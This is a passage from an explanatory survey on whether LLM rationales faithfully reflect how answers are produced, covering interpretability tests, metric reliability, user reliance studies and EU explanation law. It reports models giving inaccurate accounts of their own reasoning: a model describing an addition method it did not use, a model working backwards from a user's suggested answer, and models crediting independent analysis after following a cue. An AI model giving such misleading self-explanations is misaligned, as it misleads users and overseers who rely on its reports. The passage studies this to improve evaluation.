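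*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a probe to detect conflicts between supplied text and a model's parametric knowledge. Its system, ProbeRAG, uses GPT-4o to split the retrieved text into single statements and keeps those closest in meaning to the question. The answering model then processes each statement, and the probe uses the resulting activations to classify the statement as agreeing or conflicting with the model's parametric knowledge. ProbeRAG marks the conflicting statements, and further training increases the model's attention to them.

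The probes were right 96.5% to 98.4% of the time on test examples from the dataset used to train them, and 79.6% to 88.8% of the time on three other datasets. The lower figures matter more for new documents. Suppose one statement in ten conflicts with the model's memory, and the probe is right 85% of the time whether or not there is a conflict. Of 1,000 statements, it would correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag 135, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

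The experiments also show that a model can contain information without using it in its answers. When the supplied text contradicted what Qwen3-8B had learned in training, its accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, even though probes can detect such conflicts in models of this kind. Accuracy here means agreement with the supplied text, since the paper uses "faithful" to mean true to the context. Answers improved when the probe's detections of conflict guided training. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.7 without a probe, 60.3 with one that made random predictions, and 74.4 with a trained one.

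What the probe detects is less certain. Its training examples pair true facts with altered, false versions, and the true ones count as agreeing with the model's memory. A probe that merely recognized unlikely statements might do equally well. Facts that the model has wrong would be a good control, because the true statement would then conflict with the model's memory.

In the bridge example, such a probe might show that the inspector's report contradicts the model's memory of the bridge. It would not detect the conflict between sources A and B, because it compares each statement with the model's memory, not with the other source.

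### Changing the variable by patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a particular piece of information. An engineer runs two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers also call this causal tracing when they use it to find where a model stores or carries a fact.

Take the version of the bridge system that keeps the bridge closed because of the log. With a peak strain of 520 units (the limit is 400), it gives "safe" a probability of 0.1. With a peak of 280, the probability is 0.9. The engineer runs the first prompt again but, at one layer, replaces the activations for the log's tokens with those from the second run. If the probability of "safe" rises to 0.7, the patch has produced

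$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{520}}{p_{280} - p_{520}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.75$$

or three quarters of the effect of changing the log itself. Repeating this for other layers and tokens shows where the reading influences the answer. An effect near zero everywhere would suggest that the system ignored the log.

As in source ablation, the engineer has to treat copies as a group and patch the activations for A, C and D together.

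*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching to score explanations from models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Alignment-tuned models, which have had further training to behave as people want, tended to give more faithful and more plausible explanations. Agarwal and colleagues had argued that such training pushes models towards plausibility without rewarding faithfulness. The result suggests that explanations can become more plausible without becoming less faithful, though it doesn't refute that argument.

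#### Do the reasoning and the direct answer share a cause?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare what happens inside a model when it answers directly and when it reasons first. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as a color or a negation. The test has four steps:

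1. Have the model answer directly, and record the activations at the position of the answer.
2. Have it write a chain of thought and then answer, and record the activations at the same position.
3. List the features that are active in both runs.
4. Subtract these shared features from the direct run and measure how much less probable the answer becomes.

The last quantity is

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

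where ŷ is the answer, **r** the original activations and **r**′ the activations without the shared features. If the probability of "safe" fell from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp would be 0.6.

The tests covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The features active in the two runs generally overlapped a good deal, but the overlap hardly predicted Δp. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with about 50% by chance, a ratio (called the lift) of 1.08. *Breaking the Chain* draws the same distinction in written output, where an answer can agree with the reasoning without depending on it.

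The shared features mattered to the answer. Subtracting the same number of other active features had almost no effect, while subtracting the same number of the strongest features had only slightly more effect than subtracting the shared ones.

Wang and colleagues include only cases in which both runs give the same answer, so some of the shared features may represent the answer itself. Removing a feature that means "option B" would make option B less probable however the model had arrived at it. This is a simpler explanation for a large Δp than theirs, which treats it as evidence of a faithful chain of thought. The random controls don't rule it out, because they remove features that the two runs don't share.

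A large Δp also shows little about the text. In a case study, some features that influenced the answer did not appear in the written reasoning. The bridge system's written reasoning could therefore omit what decided its answer even when Δp is large.

### Tracing a computation with an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output. Researchers at Anthropic used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the model with a substitute built from more readable features, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. They kept the strongest connections and grouped related features. Because the substitute only approximates the original model, they then suppressed some of the features in the original and checked whether its output changed as expected from the graph.

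In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed one route estimating the sum while a parallel route computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Schools teach this method, and it is correct and would satisfy most readers, but the graph showed that the model used a different one. The mismatch would be hard to expose with a behavioral test, because both methods give the same answer whenever the model is right. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding.

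The graphs can also show whether written reasoning leads to an answer or works back from one. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. In an easier problem, with the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine, the graph matched the written steps.

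The remark about sensor drift could have arisen in the same way. If the graph showed that the model's leaning towards "safe" had prompted the remark, the rationale's claim that drift was a reason for the answer would be false. If it showed that the strain reading and the remark both contributed to the answer, the rationale would be much more credible.

However, the graphs are incomplete. The researchers report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers a single prompt, and even a short prompt can take a person hours to analyze. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, which is a serious limitation for a system that weighs sources. They can show what the model did with information from report A but not why it attended to A more than to B.

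### Unlearning a step of the reasoning

Source ablation could not test the remark about sensor drift, because no source contains it. If the model really relied on that idea, the idea came from the model's weights, and an engineer with access to them can try to remove it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe such a test, which they credit to Tutek and colleagues (2025). The experimenter splits a chain of thought into steps and, for each step, trains a copy of the model to forget the knowledge behind it. Then the experimenter asks the original question again. Under the original version of the test, the chain counts as faithful if forgetting any one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues add a graded version:

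$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of steps whose unlearning changes the answer}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

Suppose the bridge rationale has four steps, and unlearning changes the answer only for the step about drift. The original test would give the rationale full marks, and the graded version would give it 0.25. Neither score describes this case well, because the facts behind the other steps come from A, B, C and D, and the model can still read them in the prompt after unlearning. Unlearning is therefore better for testing the step about drift than for scoring the whole rationale.

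It also needs a control, because training a model to forget one fact can damage its knowledge of others. The engineer should make another copy forget something unrelated, such as a fact about road surfaces, and confirm that that copy's answer about the bridge stays the same.

Sun and colleagues note that the test covers only knowledge expressed in the chain of thought. If an unmentioned headline had influenced the answer, the rationale could still pass.

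### Do the tests prefer the faithful explanation?

All these methods, and the behavioral tests too, produce scores. An engineer needs to know whether a higher score really means a more faithful rationale. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure of this called diagnosticity. Given two explanations, u and v, of which u is the more faithful, it is the probability that metric F also ranks u higher:

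$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

A metric that scores explanations at random has a diagnosticity of 0.5. It is hard to find pairs of explanations where the more faithful one is known. Zaman and Srivastava created such pairs by editing the facts stored in models, as in the earlier example about Rihanna.

The poor results given earlier for these metrics come from their first preprint, of February 2025. The version published that November reports more favorable results and gives a tie half a point instead of counting it as a failure. For one model on the fact-checking task, this change raised simulatability from 0.013 to 0.501.

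The table gives the published results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. It omits a fourth task, on analogies, because the edits often failed there and Zaman and Srivastava consider those results unreliable.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Combining several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
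| Insert a mistake | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| Reword the reasoning | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 |
| Compare influences on the answer and the reasoning | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.442, 0.488 |
| Simulatability | 0.501, 0.507 | 0.499, 0.500 | 0.502, 0.512 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots was the only test that beat chance for both models on every task, including the analogies. Rewording was the most consistent metric in the preprint but is now among the weakest. The bridge question most resembles the last task, where even the best test scored the wrong explanation higher in roughly 30% to 40% of pairs.

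Ties don't explain all of the improvement. The dots test gives graded scores that seldom tie, yet its result for Gemma on fact-checking rose from 0.280 to 0.893. According to the published version, it also makes a large difference whether one scores the drop in the answer's probability or the size of the change in either direction. Zaman and Srivastava chose the drop, arguing that an answer that becomes *more* probable without the reasoning is no evidence that the reasoning was faithful. That is sensible, but a score so sensitive to how one calculates it needs checking on each new system.

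The test pairs are also artificial. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava "edited" a model by stating the new fact in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations to match. This resembles retrieval, which also puts facts in the prompt, but a real rationale is much longer than "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer". The method also cannot assess tests in which the model has to write a new explanation, such as the counterfactual edits suggested for the bridge.

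### How often two judges agree

Some tests also require a judgment about what the reasoning says. Young compared two of the scoring methods described earlier, the phrase search backed by a panel of models and the separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The two methods gave the same result for 73.1% of the chains of thought.

That sounds reasonable until one allows for chance. The panel method counted 82.6% of the chains as faithful and the separate judge 69.7%, so two judges who assigned verdicts at random at those rates would agree on

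$$0.826 \times 0.697 + 0.174 \times 0.303 \approx 0.628$$

or 62.8% of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.731 - 0.628}{1 - 0.628} \approx 0.28$$

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement depended heavily on the cue.

| Cue | Same verdict | κ |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 56.5% | 0.06 |
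| The model's own earlier answer | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| An answer key in the metadata | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 80.8% | 0.42 |
| All cues | 73.1% | 0.28 |

When the two methods disagreed about the professor's opinion, it was nearly always the panel method that counted the chain as faithful (883 cases, versus 2 for the separate judge). In these disagreements, the chain typically mentions the professor's suggestion but credits the model's own analysis, and the methods differ on whether a mention is enough to count as faithful.

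Young considers both readings defensible. If "faithful" means accurate about what produced the answer, the stricter one is better, because in all these cases the model switched to the professor's option after the cue appeared. A chain of thought that attributes the answer to independent analysis therefore gives the wrong cause, even if it mentions the cue. But the strict judge can also be lenient, as when it accepted a vague reference to "the expected format" as an acknowledgment of the answer key in the metadata.

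The two methods' rankings of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The interval is wide enough that the methods might rank models almost identically or almost independently. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate, and recommended publishing the range of results from several methods instead of a single figure.

Such labels also affect research on internal metrics. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checks several of its measures on two models it had already ranked using labels of what their reasoning states. Every measure showed a statistically significant difference between the models, but one, based on blocking attention, ranked them in the wrong order. Significance alone would not have revealed this error. The paper uses gradient-based measures as its main ones, partly because they gave the expected order,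 so that choice relies in part on the labels being accurate.

### Improving one score and watching the others

If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to score better on one should also raise its score on the other. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one metric, and trained the model on the best chain. In some runs they also trained it to avoid the worst. They then measured how the model's scores on the other metrics changed.

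| Trained on | Measured on | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that corrupt the reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Other tests, science questions | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Other tests, logic questions | 23 of 25 |
| One corruption test | Another corruption test, science questions | 45 of 72 |
| One corruption test | Another corruption test, logic questions | 51 of 72 |

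If training on one metric had no systematic effect on another, about half the combinations would still improve by chance. Training on one corruption test improved results on another only moderately more often than that, even though all these tests involve altering the written reasoning and observing the answer. Training on unlearning gave more consistent gains, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the better training target.

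The gains were small. On the science questions, training on the dots test raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly. Training on inserted mistakes raised it by 0.010. In the table, any increase counts as an improvement.

Sun and colleagues also read some of the new chains of thought. Improvements shared by several corruption tests usually came from reasoning that fitted the final answer better, while training on unlearning produced chains that stated more of the relevant facts. Both changes would make a bridge rationale more useful to an engineer. But a rationale can fit its answer better without describing more accurately where the answer came from, so a higher score doesn't establish that the description is more accurate. Sun and colleagues left out the cue test because its results were sensitive to the choice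 of judge.

According to Sun and colleagues, later work by Zaman and Srivastava found that unlearning and tests on the text can also lead to different conclusions about the same chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava recommend using several kinds of test together. Engineers who do this should report disagreements between the tests rather than average the results, since a rationale that passes one test and fails another has a specific weakness worth finding.

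### What stands in the way

All four methods need access to the model's activations or weights. A city that buys answers from a closed model receives only text, so the developer, or an auditor to whom the developer gives access, would have to run these tests. Testing an open model on the same four sources shows how that model reaches its answer, but the closed model may work differently.

Differences between models make such substitution risky. Wang and colleagues found that the shared features influenced the answer across most layers in Qwen3 models but only in a few layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Within a model family, the larger model scored better and showed a different pattern across its layers. They tested no models above 9 billion parameters, so their results are a weak guide to the largest models, which also reason at far greater length.

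The compute these tests require limits how often anyone can run them. Unlearning requires a separately trained copy of the model for every step, so checking a 20-step rationale takes 20 copies. Sun and colleagues used one behavioral metric, which compares the influences on the answer and the reasoning, only for evaluation because it took too much compute to use in training. Sparse autoencoders take less compute to use once trained, but each model needs its own.

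An engineer with an open model and limited time should start by patching the log, because it addresses the question that removing B left open. If swapping a high reading for a low one inside the model never changes the answer, the system probably ignored the log, and the sentence about drifting sensors did not describe a decision the system made.

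## Whether rationales help the people who read them

An engineer who has only the bridge rationale and the four texts can check whether report A exists, whether it contains the finding attributed to it, and whether the rationale discloses the conflict with log B. The engineer needs the log for the last check, because someone who opens only the cited sources won't notice a conflict that the rationale leaves out.

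Reading cannot show whether the system used A, so a reader's approval measures plausibility, and also support if the reader opened the sources.

### Agreement with human judgment

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared the plausibility of models' self-explanations with their faithfulness. Models with 1 to 70 billion parameters did three classification tasks and gave two kinds of explanation. Extractive explanations pick out the words that mattered, and counterfactual explanations rewrite the input so that the answer should change. The explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision processes. The researchers suggest that an extractive explanation is the model's guess, based on its training data.

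Some counterfactual explanations failed a simpler test, because the rewritten input didn't change the model's answer. In the bridge case, the system might write "had the inspector found cracks, the answer would have been no" but still answer "safe" when the engineer adds cracks to A, C and D, and the engineer couldn't tell this from the explanation alone.

*Mind the Gap* addresses this by generating several candidates, with more randomness than usual, and keeping one that does change the answer. If each candidate had an independent one-in-three chance of working, at least one of six would work 1 − (2/3)^6 ≈ 91% of the time. A candidate that passes gives the reader a true fact about the system but doesn't show how the system reached its original answer.

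Plausibility and faithfulness can also rise together. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models wrote counterfactuals that changed their own answers more often (a correlation of 0.87 with model size) and that were closer to human rationales. But this is a pattern across models, so it doesn't mean that the more convincing of two rationales from one model is the more faithful.

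### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment described here on how rationales affect readers. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The experimenters varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer.

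| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rating when right | Rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

(Agreement with wrong answers is high throughout because the experimenters chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

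Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the reduction from sources. When participants saw an explanation without sources, they rated the justification for a wrong answer as highly as the justification for a right one.

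The experimenters gave ChatGPT each answer, right or wrong, and asked why it was correct, so these explanations did not describe how a model had reached its answer. The results therefore show how persuasive a fluent justification can be, but not whether faithful explanations work better than unfaithful ones.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Many readers can therefore catch an error that is visible in the text. But only three explanations had this flaw, and their questions may have differed in other ways.

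Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. An engineer who opened C and D would only find the inspector's conclusion again. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim weakly.

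#### Arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted follows from the other two columns.

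| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast, since the full trace led to just as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments. They also write that explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but false trust was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. With about 100 judgments of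 wrong answers per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points, so the apparent advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers (47% against 53%) could easily be chance.

The participants also rated the traces and summaries least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. They preferred the arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. R1 wrote the traces before answering, though they may not be faithful either. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, whose participants trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones when they saw each on its own.

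#### Trust and behavior

A change in people's trust in an AI, which is an attitude, need not change their reliance on it, which is a behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in an answer about scholarly papers with their evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface, by a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.44), but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. If the study had only surveyed trust, the interface would have seemed to make people more cautious. However, a study this small could have missed a modest change in reliance.

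Readers who already agree with an answer also examine the reasoning less. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), agreement with the model's output was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning contained a planted error. Participants who noticed the error reported much lower trust, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

Professional experience only partly protects people from relying on wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance on wrong suggestions, while highlighting passages had no notable effect. When the AI was wrong and gave written reasoning without highlighting, tutors were wrong 75.0% of the time and online workers 79.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With both reasoning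 and highlighting, tutors were wrong 71.8% of the time and online workers 83.9%, a statistically significant difference.

### Does the rationale make the answer easier to verify?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations so often fail to improve decisions because they help only to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone.

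Suppose the question is whether a maze has a way through. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can quickly check a path that the system has drawn. If the check fails, the person can solve the maze unaided. When the system is right with probability a, the person alone is right with probability h, and checking is perfect, the team is right with probability

$$a + (1-a)h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with a system that is right only 10% of the time, and together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Even a poor system can therefore help if its right answers are easy to recognize.

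The benefit disappears if the question changes slightly, to which of three exits is closest, because a path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that readers would need to see the shortest path to every exit. Similarly, quoting the inspector helps the engineer check the inspection's findings, but the engineer also needs the log to compare the grounds for opening the bridge with those for closing it. Even all four texts may not be enough to verify that the bridge is safe.

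Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the system's answer, people working with the system outperformed both people alone and the system alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, showing people the system's answer and confidence without an explanation was enough for them to do so. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced their judgments.

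They conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. A drawing of a path is still useful even if the system guessed the path first and drew it afterwards. By the same argument, an engineer can use a post-rationalized citation to find the inspector's report and read it.

The argument is convincing where the reader can fully verify the answer, but Fok and Weld limit it to isolated decisions and accept that explanations have other uses. An auditor wants to know whether the system counts copied sources, because that flaw will affect other bridges. A person contesting a decision needs to know which fact to challenge. If the rationale cites sensor drift but the system was counting texts, proving that the sensors are accurate will not change the answer. Someone predicting the system's future errors also needs an accurate account. The contestable argument graphs described earlier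 meet part of this need, because changing a score has a known effect on the answer.

### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

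Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so that article's date appears unchanged.

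Its practical effect before December 2027 is less clear, because the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The text also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a separate right, under data protection law, in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the ruling, as summarized in the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organization responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied"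 so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Neither provision uses "faithful" as a legal standard or prescribes a test for it. The ruling comes close to requiring faithfulness, because a plausible explanation based on data that wasn't used would not describe what the organization "actually applied". Under the ruling, the invalid counterfactuals in *Mind the Gap* are also a practical concern, because a lender that asked a language model what would have changed the result, and passed on the reply without testing it, could give the customer false information. Article 86 is less explicit. A misleading account of the system's role would hardly be "meaningful", but the wording doesn't clearly require an account of how a model weighed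 its sources. Neither text requires a complete description of the model's internals.

### How to test rationales on readers

A sound evaluation must include wrong answers, since a rationale that persuades everyone will look excellent if the system is always right. It should also report reliance on right and wrong answers separately, because overall accuracy can reward persuasion. Kim and colleagues' figures show how. When Theta was right half the time, participants were right 47.7% of the time with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, the ranking would have reversed:

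$$\text{explanations: } 0.9 \times 78.2 + 0.1 \times 17.2 = 72.1\%$$

$$\text{sources: } 0.9 \times 73.4 + 0.1 \times 31.8 = 69.2\%$$

Explanations would score higher because they would lead people to agree with the system more often, even though people would catch fewer errors. Accepting every answer would score 90%, higher than either condition. An evaluation should therefore also compare the readers' decisions with those of the system alone and people alone.

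Fok and Weld object to calling reliance inappropriate just because the answer was wrong. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, it is sensible for the person to follow the system, even in the rare case where it errs. This is a good reason not to blame a reader for one decision, but how often readers follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones, measured over many cases, are still useful for comparing rationales.

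An evaluator of the bridge system could collect past cases in which later inspections settled whether the bridge was safe, including enough of the system's mistakes to measure how often engineers catch them. Some engineers would see only the answer, others the answer and sources, and others the rationale as well. Each would accept or reject the answer and mark where any error occurred. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives separate scores for detecting an error and locating it, so a reader who rejects an answer for the wrong reason doesn't get full credit. Palod and colleagues paid participants for correct judgments, which gave them a reason to read carefully. Ratings of trust and clarity can accompany these measures but shouldn't replace them.

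Adding another group would help test whether faithfulness itself affects readers' decisions. This group would see the same answers and sources, but with rationales that earlier tests had shown to be unfaithful and that were similar in length and quality to the faithful ones. If this group decided as well as the engineers who saw faithful rationales, the benefit would have come from something else, such as a clear summary of the evidence.
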